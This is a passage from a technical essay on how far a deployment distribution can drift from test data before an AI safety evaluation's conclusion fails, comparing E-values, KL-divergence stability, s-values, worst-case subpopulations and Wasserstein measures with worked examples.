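| 0.1% | 20% | 200 | 10.5 | 48 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | impossible | impossible |

A feature present in 1% of test prompts and 20% of prompts in use must multiply the failure rate by b = 91, nearly five times the value implied by the bounding factor. Making the feature rarer in the test lowers the required b only up to a point. If the feature appears in 20% of prompts in use, b must exceed 46 even if the feature was almost absent from the test, because the other 80% of prompts dilute its effect. If it appears in only 5% of prompts in use, b must exceed 181.

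VanderWeele and Ding concede that a rare confounder biases an estimate less than the E-value allows for. Two years later, VanderWeele and colleagues suggested avoiding the measure when researchers know the confounder is rare. But Sjölander (2020) proved in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* that the E-value is "never unnecessarily pessimistic" about what is logically possible, because some confounder of exactly that strength would explain the result away. The same is true of deployment, because the arrangement in the table's first row is possible for any threshold below 100%.

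In the worst case, every deployment prompt has the hidden feature, and whether that is plausible depends on how the feature gets into deployment. If a company ships a product with web browsing always on, and only one test prompt in twenty ran with browsing, the worst case is close to the company's plan. When users bring the feature themselves, as with pasted documents, it will rarely appear in every prompt, so the E-value makes the conclusion look easier to overturn than it is.

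### Testing the premise

The deployment version assumes that a prompt with a pasted document fails 5% of the time in both settings. In Ding and VanderWeele's terms, deployment has no effect of its own once the feature is fixed. Medical researchers treat this as the sceptic's hypothesis and calculate how much confounding would make it fit the data, but a safety evaluator who uses the deployment version has to accept it as true.

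The premise fails under concept shift, for example when live use gives the model new tools, and it is least secure when the model can tell the two settings apart. Let c be the largest factor by which failure at the same value of the feature increases in deployment. The bound becomes

q/p ≤ c × ab/(a + b − 1)

If c is 2, the hidden feature only has to account for the remaining factor of 5, so the E-value drops from 19.5 to 9.5. If c is 3, the E-value drops to 6.1.

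Developers can check the premise on features they have since learned to record. Suppose that after release a developer draws 2,000 live prompts with pasted documents, scores the responses by the original rule and finds 200 failures, or 10%. The developer then runs the same 2,000 prompts in the test setup. If only 100 fail there, identical prompts fail twice as often in live use, so c is at least 2 and the premise is wrong. If other prompts behave as before, the overall failure rate is then 2.04% instead of 1.04%. If 200 fail in the test setup too, the setup does not explain the higher failure rate. The live documents must differ from the test documents in some further way, and "contains a pasted document" was too coarse a description of the feature.

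The original test could not have settled this, because five failures in 100 prompts are compatible with a true failure rate from 1.6% to 11.3% at 95% confidence. A successful check on one recorded feature is also only indirect evidence about hidden features.

An analyst can try to make the premise hold by describing the feature more finely, until it includes everything that affects the response, but this makes a and b grow. Once the description is fine enough that some kinds of prompt never cause a failure, b is infinite, B equals a, and the tipping point returns to the 10 of Tan's model. If the description includes the live setting, the test contains no examples of it, so a is infinite too. The E-value is therefore more informative than Γ only for fairly coarse features, where the model sometimes fails both with and without the feature.

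### Selection bias and several biases at once

Epidemiologists have extended the bounding factor from confounding to selection, which is closer to the problem of deployment. Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, consider studies that include only part of the population they are about. One example is a Brazilian study that found an odds ratio of 73.1 for the association between Zika virus and microcephaly, a birth defect. The study included live births and stillbirths but missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Poor access to medical care, for instance, might affect both which pregnancies were missing and which involved the defect.

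Selection can distort the exposed and unexposed groups separately, so Smith and VanderWeele multiply two bounding factors, one for each group, each computed from two associations. With associations of 2 and 1.7 in the infected group and 2 and 1.5 in the uninfected group, the product is 1.51, which reduces the ratio of 73.1 only to 48.4. If all four associations are equal, each must reach 16.6 to explain the whole result, or 6.7 to explain the lower confidence limit of 13.0. These values are the E-values of the square roots of 73.1 and 13.0, because two equal bounding factors that multiply to a given ratio must each equal its square root.

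The same reasoning applies to a comparison between two models. In the earlier example, model A failed on 32 prompts in all and model B on 50, a ratio of 1.56. If deployment could raise A's failure rate but not lower B's, the E-value would be 2.5. If it could also lower B's, four associations of about 1.8 each would be enough to erase A's lead.

Checking whether a single model stays below a threshold involves only one group. *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* (Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2025) contains the nearest published result, a bound on the outcome rate in one exposure group across the whole population. The observed part of the group keeps its observed rate, and the rate in the unobserved part can be at most B times as high, up to 100%. For deployment, this bound is useful when the test represents some of the use. If half of all prompts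 come from an existing product that the evaluators sampled well, and half from a new one, the new product's failure rate must be 19 times the existing product's to bring the overall rate to 1%. The E-value for the new product is then about 37.5.

This bound, like Smith and VanderWeele's result for a whole population, requires the outcome to be independent of selection given the exposure and the hidden feature. Zetterstrom and colleagues call that assumption "strong in many real-world applications". The deployment version needs the same assumption, in the form of equal failure rates.

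Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, combine confounding, selection and measurement error by multiplying their bounds. A single confounder must have two associations of about 7.5 to produce a risk ratio of 4 when there is no true effect. If all three biases operate, seven associations of about 1.89 are enough. In a study of Zimbabwean toddlers, HIV infection before birth was associated with a 6.75 times higher risk of wasting. The ordinary E-value for that ratio is 13.0, but it falls to 4.64 if selection can contribute as well as confounding. Smith and colleagues do not expect all the associations to be equal in practice, but offer the combined figure as a way to think about alternative explanations.

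In a safety evaluation, the most likely measurement error is in the grading. Suppose an automated grader catches only half of the unsafe responses. The true failure rate in the test is then 0.2%, a factor of 5 below the threshold. If live tools also double the failure rate at each value of the hidden feature, the remaining factor is 2.5, and the E-value falls from 19.5 to 4.4. Both doublings are plausible. An evaluator who reports 19.5 is assuming that the grader is accurate and that the failure rate at each value of the hidden feature stays the same in deployment.

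### The dispute over E-values

E-values drew criticism soon after they appeared. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum warned in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (2019) that automating the calculation "may give an excuse not to think seriously about confounding". They preferred careful sensitivity analyses that examine how common and how strong the known confounders are. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and Charles Poole joined the critics in 2020. The critics agree that the E-value only transforms the observed ratio and adds no information, according to Sjölander and Greenland's summary of the debate in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (2022).

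VanderWeele and colleagues accept this but argue that the scale still helps. Two studies might both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with lower confidence limits of 1.04 and 1.12. The E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders strong enough to reach 1.49 on both associations are much rarer than those that reach 1.24. Most readers would treat the two studies as equally convincing, because few people can convert risk ratios to E-values in their heads.

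This defence is weaker for deployment shift. At large ratios the E-value is almost exactly twice the ratio minus a half, so anyone can convert a ratio of 10 into an E-value of 19.5. Raising τ from 1% to 2% would lift the E-value from 19.5 to 39.5 without any new evidence about the model. Readers need to see p and τ beside the E-value to tell whether a low p or a high τ made it large.

Ioannidis and colleagues also pointed out that dozens of modest confounders could add up to a strong one. In the running example, four independent features would be enough if each were present in a third of test prompts and every deployment prompt, and each tripled the failure rate. Together they would multiply the overall rate by 10.5 and push it over the threshold, although no single association is above 3. This doesn't contradict the E-value of 19.5, which applies to the four features combined. A prompt with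 all four is 81 times as common in deployment as in the test, and it fails 81 times as often as a prompt with none. But a reader who compares each feature separately with 19.5 will be wrongly reassured, because each is far weaker than that.

VanderWeele and colleagues reply that the associations were always meant to cover all the unmeasured confounders at once. They add that if those confounders could plausibly raise the risk fivefold, researchers should perhaps set the study aside and look for better data. They also argue that a coarsened version of the confounders is often enough. In one of their examples, the exact confounder has an infinite a and a b of 55.6. Sorting it into five categories reduces these to 2.17 and 1.55 and leaves a bias of less than 1%. Sjölander and Greenland doubt that anyone can guess the strength of a hypothetical, coarsened version of an unmeasured confounder.

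Weak features can add up, and this is a more serious problem for deployment than for most medical studies because a product launch changes many things at once. An agent that works inside a company's software, for example, may bring longer sessions, more tools and more pasted text. But the advice to get better data is much easier for evaluators to follow, since they can often build a few thousand long, tool-using test sessions in weeks, while an epidemiologist may wait years for another cohort.

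The most striking evidence in the dispute comes from the E-value ignoring how common a confounder is. Sjölander and Greenland used the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether taking anti-inflammatory painkillers was associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. For a simulation, they treated 14 recorded traits as the complete set of confounders, which gave a true risk ratio of 1.15. Leaving out all 14 raised the ratio only to 1.24, a bias of 7%, with an E-value of 1.79. The omitted traits' actual associations were 9.93 and 261. These were so large because each compares extreme combinations of the 14 traits, which hardly any patients have. The bounding factor allowed a distortion of 9.6, but the actual distortion was 1.08. After they adjusted for the five most influential traits, the bias was below 1%, but the bound still allowed a true ratio as low as 0.70.

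Sjölander and Greenland conclude that E-values can mislead in both directions. Optimists who see a large E-value underestimate how strong the hidden associations are, while pessimists who know they are strong overestimate the bias, because strong associations between rare extremes cause little bias. They also quote a 2021 paper by MacLehose and colleagues, who called E-values for unsuspected confounders an exercise in "unwarranted paranoia" and argued that epidemiology has no history of a previously unsuspected confounder completely overturning a plausible finding.

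Both errors are possible with ordinary users, whose prompts vary in far more than 14 ways. The pessimist's error is less likely where a developer adds a feature to every session or attackers look for the extreme combinations, because those combinations are then no longer rare. The argument from history doesn't help much, because AI evaluation is too new to have a comparable record.

There is also no agreed cut-off for a large E-value. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis*, a study of cancer rates, describes values above nine as high and gives 1.25 as the usual minimum for a potentially causal effect. VanderWeele and colleagues reject such fixed standards. An E-value of 2 indicates a more robust result in a study of deaths from all causes, where risk ratios of 2 are uncommon, than in a study of suicide, where several known risk factors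 have risk ratios of 5 or 10. *Causality or confounding?* agrees and gives an example. A meta-analysis found 1.41 times as many miscarriages among women who took antidepressants, a ratio with an E-value of 2.17. Alcohol use was known to have associations stronger than 2.17 with both antidepressant use and miscarriage, so it could explain the result.

Judging by context is harder in AI safety because the field lacks a century of published risk ratios to compare with. Evaluators can start from the features they did record, as Zetterstrom and colleagues suggest for medical data. In the earlier example, long conversations made up 50% of the test and 90% of use, so a is 1.8. They failed nine times as often as single questions, so b is 9. The bounding factor is 1.65, close to the actual increase of 1.64. Another feature of that strength would leave the model well below its threshold. However, the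 comparison depends on which features evaluators chose to record, and the pasted documents, with a b of 99, would have been far outside the range.

Both sides see a use for the E-value in assessing a single confounder. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, consider it most helpful when a single known confounder was not measured, or when researchers have adjusted for all the known ones. Sjölander and Greenland accept it as a quick check on whether a single suspected confounder deserves further work. VanderWeele and Mathur would also count it a success if the debate over E-values led people to run fuller analyses.

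For a safety evaluation, that further work often takes little effort. An evaluator who suspects pasted documents can count them in the test, ask the product team how common they will be, and run 1,000 more prompts that contain one. If 50 of those fail, the failure rate for such prompts is between about 3.7% and 6.5%. If a fifth of all prompts in use contain documents, then under the same premise of equal failure rates, the overall rate would be between about 0.8% and 1.3%. The company would then know that the model may well exceed its threshold, which it could not have learned from an E-value of 19.5.

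## Distributionally robust evaluation: searching for the worst nearby distribution

In distributionally robust evaluation, the analyst chooses a way to measure the distance between two distributions and decides how far Q might lie from P, then searches all the distributions within that distance of P for the one on which the model performs worst. Unlike Γ and the E-value, this method doesn't describe a hidden feature, and the analyst doesn't have to say what might change in deployment.

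### Fixing the distance or fixing the failure rate

An analyst can run this search by fixing the distance and reporting the highest failure rate that any distribution within it could produce. But the analyst has to choose the distance, and few people can tell whether 0.05, for example, is large. Namkoong and colleagues describe making this choice in a principled way as a longstanding open problem. With their stability measure, the analyst instead sets a tolerable failure rate and solves for the distance, as in every tipping-point analysis.

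Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, proposed a closely related measure, which they too present as a form of sensitivity analysis. Both measures use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log density ratio averaged over the shifted distribution Q. It is zero when Q equals P, and infinite if Q includes anything that P could never produce. In the running example, where the model failed on 0.1% of test prompts, the KL divergence and the worst failure rate correspond as follows.

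| KL divergence from the test | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.56% |
| 0.0141 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |

An evaluator who was sure that deployment lay within 0.005 of the test would look up that distance in the table and report 0.56%. If the evaluator knew only that τ is 1%, they would look up 1% and report the corresponding distance, 0.0141.

### The closest distribution that crosses the threshold

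Let R be the loss for a response, for example 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe, and let w be the density ratio of the input that produced it. The task is to find the weights w that minimize the KL divergence while bringing the average loss in deployment to τ. The weights must average one under P because Q's total probability must be one.

Raising the weight of one kind of input increases the KL divergence at a rate of ln w + 1 and increases the average cost at a rate of R. At the best solution, no exchange of weight among inputs can reduce the divergence while leaving both the average cost and the total weight unchanged. This requires ln w to rise in a straight line with R, so

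w = exp(λR) ÷ average of exp(λR) under P

The number λ (lambda, unrelated to the Λ of the outcome bounds) is whatever value brings the average cost up to τ. The worst nearby distribution therefore keeps every kind of input that P contained but tilts the mix towards the costly ones. The smallest divergence is

largest value over λ of: λτ − ln(average of exp(λR) under P)

A computer can find this by trying values of a single number, although the original problem was a search over all possible distributions.

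When responses only pass or fail, R takes two values and so does w. Failing inputs become τ/p times as common and passing inputs (1 − τ)/(1 − p) times as common. Averaging the logs of these two ratios under Q gives

smallest KL divergence = τ × ln(τ/p) + (1 − τ) × ln((1 − τ)/(1 − p))

In the running example, this is 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln 0.991, or 0.0141. If the evaluators start from the upper confidence limit of 0.17% instead of the observed rate, the value falls to 0.0095. The worst-case distribution that gives 0.0141 is the same one that gave a Γ of 10.1.

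A divergence of 0.0141 can be interpreted in terms of chance. Namkoong and colleagues point out that their measure is the rate function of large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies very unlikely averages. The chance that m prompts drawn from the test distribution have a failure rate of at least τ is at most exp(−m × 0.0141). For 1,000 prompts, that is less than one in a million. A deployment at the tipping point therefore looks like an extremely unlucky batch of test prompts, and luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of prompts grows.

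The same method works for graded harm. The nine responses in the earlier example have harm scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4, which average 1. Suppose an average of 2 is unacceptable. The closest distribution with that average makes the response scoring 4 about 3.25 times as common and the harmless responses about half as common. Responses scoring 1 become 0.81 times as common, and the response scoring 2 becomes 1.29 times as common. The divergence from the original distribution is 0.25. The weight rises smoothly with harm, unlike in the bound on outcomes, which used one weight above a cut-off and another below it.

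In a 2022 experiment, Namkoong and colleagues compared three rules for scheduling jobs on a single server, where the cost of each job grew with the square of the time it spent in the system. The rules were a neural network trained on a simulator, a simple formula that combines how fast the cost of waiting is rising with how fast the server can finish the job, and serving jobs in order of arrival. Across 100,000 simulated runs under the training conditions, the network had the lowest average cost, at 1,869, against 1,904 for the formula and 2,337 for order of arrival. With the threshold set at about twice the network's average, the formula had the highest stability, at 0.236, followed by the network at 0.225 and order of arrival at 0.108. The formula also held up better than the network when the team simulated five particular shifts, such as a sudden rise in arrivals or a gradual slowdown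 of the server, as the small gap in stability had suggested but the average costs had not.

### Why rare, extreme costs are hard to measure

Exponential weights put most emphasis on the largest costs, which appear least often in a test. Namkoong and colleagues proved how this affects the error in the estimated stability when the tail of the costs resembles that of a Gamma distribution, a standard model for skewed positive quantities. When the threshold is modest, the error shrinks at the usual square-root rate, so four times as much data halves it. Once the threshold passes a certain level, the error shrinks more slowly, and they show that no other estimation method could do substantially better.

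Under their result, the slowdown for the Gamma distribution itself begins when the threshold is twice the average cost. At four times the average, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data, and at ten times the average, about 1,000 times as much. Even these rates assume the analyst knows how quickly the tail thins out. If that is unknown too, the error can shrink as slowly as one over the logarithm of the sample size, so going from a thousand observations to a million would only halve it.

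The theorem doesn't cover pass-or-fail scores. The loss on a response can't exceed 1, and the stability depends only on p, so the ordinary square-root rule applies at every threshold. The theorem is a concern for evaluations whose losses have no upper limit, such as the money an AI agent might lose. Suppose the largest loss in a test was $10,000. Reweighting the test results can never produce an average loss above $10,000, so an analyst who set a higher threshold would compute an infinite stability, and the model would appear perfectly safe only because the test was too small to include a larger loss.

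### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler put the minimum divergence on a scale from 0 to 1. They define the s-value of a quantity as exp(−KL) for the closest distribution at which that quantity equals zero. They intended it for findings whose sign matters, such as whether a treatment helps or harms. For a safety evaluation, the quantity is the failure rate minus τ, and the s-value in the running example is exp(−0.0141), or 0.986. The closer the s-value is to 1, the smaller the shift needed to overturn the conclusion.

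With an s-value of 0.986, the running example looks extremely fragile. Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect people to use s-values mainly for ranking, but for readers who want a cut-off they suggest, from experience, treating anything above 0.6 as a sign of instability. That cut-off does not work for rare failures. With τ at 1%, a model would need a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ to bring its s-value down to 0.6. This is because KL divergence averages the log density ratio over all deployment traffic, and only one response in a hundred has to be a failure to reach the threshold. The other 99 keep the average low even when failing inputs have become enormously more common. The s-value can still rank models evaluated against the same threshold, but 0.986 is not evidence that this model is unsafe.

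The variable-specific s-value is more informative. It lets the mix of one recorded feature change while the distribution of everything else given that feature stays fixed. Suppose the evaluators in the running example had recorded which prompts contained a pasted document. For the failure rate to reach 1%, documents would have to appear in 19.2% of prompts, up from 1%. That change has a KL divergence of 0.40, nearly thirty times the general tipping point, and the s-value is 0.67. For the split between single questions and long conversations, the s-value is 0 because the model fails on 0.02% of the questions and 0.18% of the conversations, so no mixture of the two can reach 1%. An evaluator comparing these figures would learn that counting pasted documents after release matters far more than counting long conversations.

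Gupta and Rothenhäusler use s-values in this way to decide what data to collect. They analysed a 1970s employment programme that randomly assigned 722 people to receive help or not. The programme raised earnings by an estimated $820, with a standard error of $492. Changing the distribution of a single trait, such as age, education or previous earnings, was enough to reverse the sign of the effect. Such a reversal occurred within the data, where the estimated effect was a gain of $1,637 in a subset of 445 people that earlier researchers had extracted, but a loss of $848 among the remaining people.

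The pair then pretended to know only the average age, education and previous earnings of a new population. They reweighted the old data to match those three averages while staying as close as possible to the original distribution in KL divergence. The reweighted estimate was closer to the truth than the unadjusted one. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a prompt belongs to a long conversation, this method is the same as ordinary adjustment. It is more useful for features with many values, such as session length, when the company knows the average but not the full distribution.

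### The worst tenth of the traffic

Some people may find a measure based on shares of the test traffic easier to picture than KL divergence. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, measure how badly a model does on the worst subset containing at least a share α of the test traffic. Alternatively, the evaluator can set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which the model's loss on the worst subset stays within that limit.

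In the running example, the worst tenth of the test consists of 1,000 prompts that include all ten failures, so its failure rate is 1%. The conclusion therefore no longer holds if deployment looks like that tenth. In general, the tipping point is p/τ when the analyst may select any part of the test. Using the upper confidence limit of 0.17% for p gives a tipping point of about 17%. A share of one tenth allows no input to become more than ten times as common, so the 10% here is the inverse of the 10 on Tan's scale.

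Picking out all ten failures requires knowing the outcomes in advance. Li and colleagues let the analyst choose recorded attributes and form subpopulations from those alone. With pasted documents as the only attribute, the search can't separate failing prompts from passing ones in the same category. The smallest acceptable share is then 5.2%, which includes all the prompts with documents and about four times as many without. With conversation type as the only attribute, no subpopulation reaches a 1% failure rate, however small. Adding attributes makes the search more pessimistic, until it can isolate every failure and the smallest acceptable share returns to 10%.

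Attributes such as age and prompt length take many values, so few test cases share the same combination. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes. They average its predictions over the share α of cases with the highest predicted loss, then correct for that model's errors. This is practical when losses vary across thousands of cases. A safety evaluation with ten failures gives the second model very little to learn from, and it could easily miss a rare, dangerous combination or flag a safe one as dangerous.

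A test of the method used satellite images that show 62 kinds of building or land use. Four image classifiers trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 were 59% to 61% accurate on new pictures from the same period. A version of the DenseNet network had the lowest average loss, but a different classifier did best in the worst-case evaluation. It was built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. On pictures from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP classifier's accuracy fell to 56%, while the others fell to between 51% and 53%. In Africa, where all four did worst on these later pictures, it scored 38% and the others scored 31% to 33%. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the test compared only four classifiers. The method also did not predict how far any classifier's accuracy would fall.

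In a second test, which involved predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients, the error in the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well on the worst 5% as more elaborate models, so a search for the worst case can also justify keeping a simpler model.

### Letting only some things change

A worst-case search often finds a distribution that nobody expects to see in deployment. If every feature of the distribution is allowed to change, the search will change whichever ones raise the failure rate most. In the running example, nine of the ten failures came from long conversations, so the search would increase the share of long conversations even if the company knew from its logs exactly how common they were.

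*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) lets the analyst divide the variables into three groups: those whose distribution is fixed, those that may shift given the fixed ones, and the rest, which respond to both as they did in the test. The method then finds the worst part of the data in which the fixed variables have the same distribution as in the whole. An evaluator could hold the proportion of conversations at its known level of 90% and search for the worst part within conversations and single questions separately. The smallest acceptable share is then 16.4% (1 divided by the earlier tipping point of 6.1) instead of 10%.

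Their example was a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors order a laboratory test more readily for some patients than for others, and a model may rely on whether a doctor ordered it. The team held patients' demographics and sepsis status fixed and let only test ordering shift. They developed the model on records from one hospital, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients, and searched for the worst case in a separate sample of 10,000 patients from that hospital. At a second hospital with similar patients, doctors ordered the test for 23%. The worst 39% of the first hospital's sample had the same ordering rate, so the team used the model's accuracy on that part to predict its accuracy at the second hospital. The accuracy observed there was close to the prediction and within its 95% confidence interval.

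This is a better check than most because it used a real change of setting that was not part of the search. But it covers only one model at one new hospital, and Li and colleagues report errors in the proof behind the method and argue that the estimator does not remove bias as Subbaswamy and colleagues intended. If they are right, the confidence intervals may be too narrow or in the wrong place, and one successful check cannot rule that out.

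Restricting the variables doesn't guarantee a plausible result either. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) constructs a simple case in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. For any subpopulation smaller than 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital would do this, but a reader who saw only "worst 20%" would not know that the figure described such a hospital.

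Instead of using subpopulations, the analyst can specify how the odds of chosen features change. For example, the odds that a patient is tested might double for everyone, or change by different amounts for sick and healthy patients, and the analyst can limit how far those amounts differ. In the running example, the odds that a prompt contains a pasted document would have to rise by a factor of 23.5. A product manager can judge the likelihood of that increase much more easily than the likelihood of a KL divergence of 0.40.

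Searching over many such changes at once is slow and noisy, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the original distribution with a quadratic formula that can be maximised quickly. They tested this on a classifier that predicted gender from artificial images of faces. A generator produced the faces from a list of attributes, such as age, baldness and lipstick, so the team could create new data for any shift the search found. The search could adjust 31 odds, subject to a limit on their combined size. Across 100 runs, the shifts it found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one typical run, the shift included an increase in baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size did as much damage as the shift from that run.

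The experiment also showed that searching limited data for the worst case can exaggerate how bad it is. When the team searched by reweighting the data directly, the method predicted that accuracy would fall to 82.1%, but accuracy in fresh data from the same shift was 88.9%. The search had found a region where the estimate was badly wrong, because a noisy estimate looks worst where chance has pushed it down. With ten failures in 10,000 prompts, an evaluator who searches hundreds of combinations of features will almost certainly find a few that look alarming by chance. Running fresh prompts with the suspect combination would help show whether the weakness is real.

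### Moving inputs to new values

All the methods so far reweight inputs that the test already contained. If the test had only clean text, and users misspell words or paste in garbled tables, no set of weights can represent the change. Optimal transport can measure it using the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, this is how far one must carry the earth, on average, to turn one pile into the other. The distance can be small even when the two distributions have no inputs in common.

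*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of change, altering inputs and changing their weights. Each has its own penalty, and the method finds the combination with the smallest total penalty that raises the loss to a chosen level. Setting either penalty to infinity rules out that kind of change. When only reweighting is allowed, the measure reduces to those of Namkoong and colleagues and of Gupta and Rothenhäusler.

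In the second case, when outcomes are pass or fail, each passing input has a distance to the nearest version of itself on which the model fails, and the search alters the inputs with the shortest distances first. In the running example, 90 more prompts have to fail before the rate reaches 1%. If at least 90 of the passing prompts would fail after a one-word change, changing 90 words across the 10,000 prompts is enough, an average of 0.009 words per prompt. If every passing prompt needed at least 20 changed words, the average would be at least 0.18.

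Finding the nearest failing version of a prompt amounts to attacking the model, and an unsuccessful attack does not prove that no closer failure exists. For neural networks, Blanchet and colleagues search by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that increases the loss. A weak search can miss the nearest failure, which overstates the distance and makes the model look more stable than it is. Reweighting noisy data produces the opposite error, so an evaluator who uses both methods should not assume that a combined figure is conservative.

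In one experiment, Blanchet and colleagues predicted whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 2,000 people, then used another 2,000 to find which single feature needed the smallest shift to push the error rate to 40%. For both models, the most sensitive features included whether a person was American Indian. This led the team to check accuracy by racial group, and they found that the neural network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the worst-off group. Retraining the network to withstand shifts in the American Indian feature alone improved the worst-off group's accuracy more than retraining it to withstand shifts in all the racial features at once.

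They also compared ways of training a model to be robust. Networks trained to withstand altered inputs were the most stable when the measure emphasised alterations, and networks trained to focus on high-loss cases were the most stable when it emphasised reweighting. The relative penalties on the two kinds of change therefore affect which model looks safer, and an evaluator should set them before seeing the results.

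These experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and tested scheduling rules, classifiers and predictors of medical or economic outcomes. More recently, Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, still worked with tables and images and left text for later. They change the average of a chosen feature, such as age or the brightness of an image, while moving the data as little as possible in Wasserstein distance. For a simple average, this means adding the same amount to everyone's value. When they raised the average age this way in a dataset of 48,842 people, their models predicted high incomes more often, up to an average age of about 50. They could not say whether the models had become less accurate, because the true incomes of people with altered ages are unknown.

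Safety evaluators are better off in this respect because their scoring rule grades the model's response. They can alter a prompt, run it again and grade the new response without needing a ground-truth label. But they lack a good measure of distance between prompts. If they count changed words, two prompts that differ only in "do" and "do not" are close together, although they may ask for opposite things, and a faithful translation is far from the original. Evaluators could use a language model to judge how similar two prompts are in meaning, but then the tipping point would depend on that model's judgement as well as on the tested model's behaviour.

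## Why the measures can disagree about the same evaluation

The running example looks sturdy by three of the measures so far. Overturning it would take a density ratio of 10, a Γ of 10.1 or an E-value of 19.5. But a shift with a KL divergence of only 0.0141 would be enough to overturn it, which makes it look fragile.

The measures differ in more than their units. We can call the running example evaluation A and imagine an evaluation B that tests for a milder fault, such as giving medical advice without a caveat. The model commits this fault in 10% of test responses, and the company tolerates up to 30%.

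| Tipping point | Evaluation A (p = 0.1%, τ = 1%) | Evaluation B (p = 10%, τ = 30%) | Sturdier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ | 10.1 | 3.9 | A |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 3 | A |
| E-value | 19.5 | 5.4 | A |
| Worst subpopulation (smaller is sturdier) | 10% | 33% | A |
| KL divergence | 0.0141 | 0.154 | B |
| s-value (smaller is sturdier) | 0.986 | 0.858 | B |

The measures disagree because they differ in what they count as a large shift. They all use the same evidence, since with pass-or-fail scores and no recorded features, every figure in the table follows from p and τ alone. A difference in units cannot explain the disagreement, because changing units cannot reverse a ranking.

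### Factors and amounts

To overturn evaluation A, failing prompts must rise from 1 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000. That is a tenfold increase, but it requires replacing only 9 of every 1,000 prompts. To overturn evaluation B, they must rise from 100 to 300 in 1,000, which is only a threefold increase but requires replacing 200 of every 1,000.

The first four measures depend mainly on the factor. KL divergence also depends on how much traffic changes, because it averages the log density ratio over all deployment inputs. Failing inputs contribute 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, in evaluation A and 0.30 × ln 3, or 0.33, in evaluation B. Passing inputs, which become slightly rarer, subtract 0.009 and 0.176. The log of A's factor is only about twice the log of B's, while failing inputs have thirty times as much weight in B. An evaluation with a failure rate of 1% and a threshold of 10% would have the same density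 ratio and E-value as A, but its KL divergence would be 0.144, about ten times A's.

In *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022) show that a shift with a KL divergence of δ can move the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one by at most √(2δ). By this formula, A's tipping point corresponds to a move of 0.17 standard deviations and B's to 0.55. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann also warn that very small shifts can usually reverse a finding if any kind of shift is allowed, so A's s-value of 0.986 is not unusual.

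A small KL divergence also means that a shift is hard to detect. In evaluation A, by the large-deviations bound that Namkoong and colleagues use, 213 test prompts are enough to keep the probability of a 1% failure rate arising by luck below 5%. In evaluation B, 20 prompts are enough to do the same for a 30% failure rate. The shift that overturns A could therefore go unnoticed for longer in a small sample of scored live traffic.

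Even Γ and the density ratio can rank evaluations differently when failures are common. An evaluation with a failure rate of 30% and a threshold of 80% has a Γ of 9.3 and a density ratio of 2.7, which makes it sturdier than B by Γ but more fragile by density ratio. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, notes that Cornfield's original conditions apply to ratios of rates, and that converting odds ratios to ratios of rates is sometimes problematic.

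### Shifts that only one measure tolerates

The disagreement matters when an evaluator compares a tipping point with a shift that might happen, such as these three from the running example. In the second row, one large customer constantly sends a template that always makes the model fail.

| Shift | Largest density ratio | KL divergence | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations rise from 50% to 90% | 1.8 | 0.37 | 0.16% |
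| One template rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand | 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.20% |
| Pasted documents rise from 1% to 20% | 20 | 0.43 | 1.04% |

The rise in long conversations is well within the density-ratio limit of 10, so an evaluator using that limit would rightly keep the conclusion. The shift's KL divergence is 26 times the tipping point because most of the traffic has changed, even though the change hardly affects failures.

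The template has the opposite pattern. It exceeds the density-ratio limit by a factor of 100,000, but its KL divergence is just below the limit of 0.0141. The conclusion still holds because the template makes up only a thousandth of the traffic. Pasted documents exceed both limits, and in that case the failure rate crosses the threshold.

If a shift stays below either tipping point, the failure rate stays below 1%. If it exceeds one of them, that measure no longer guarantees a rate below 1%, though the rate may still be that low. An evaluator therefore only needs to justify assuming that the shift stays below one tipping point, even if the other looks alarming.

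### How the families connect

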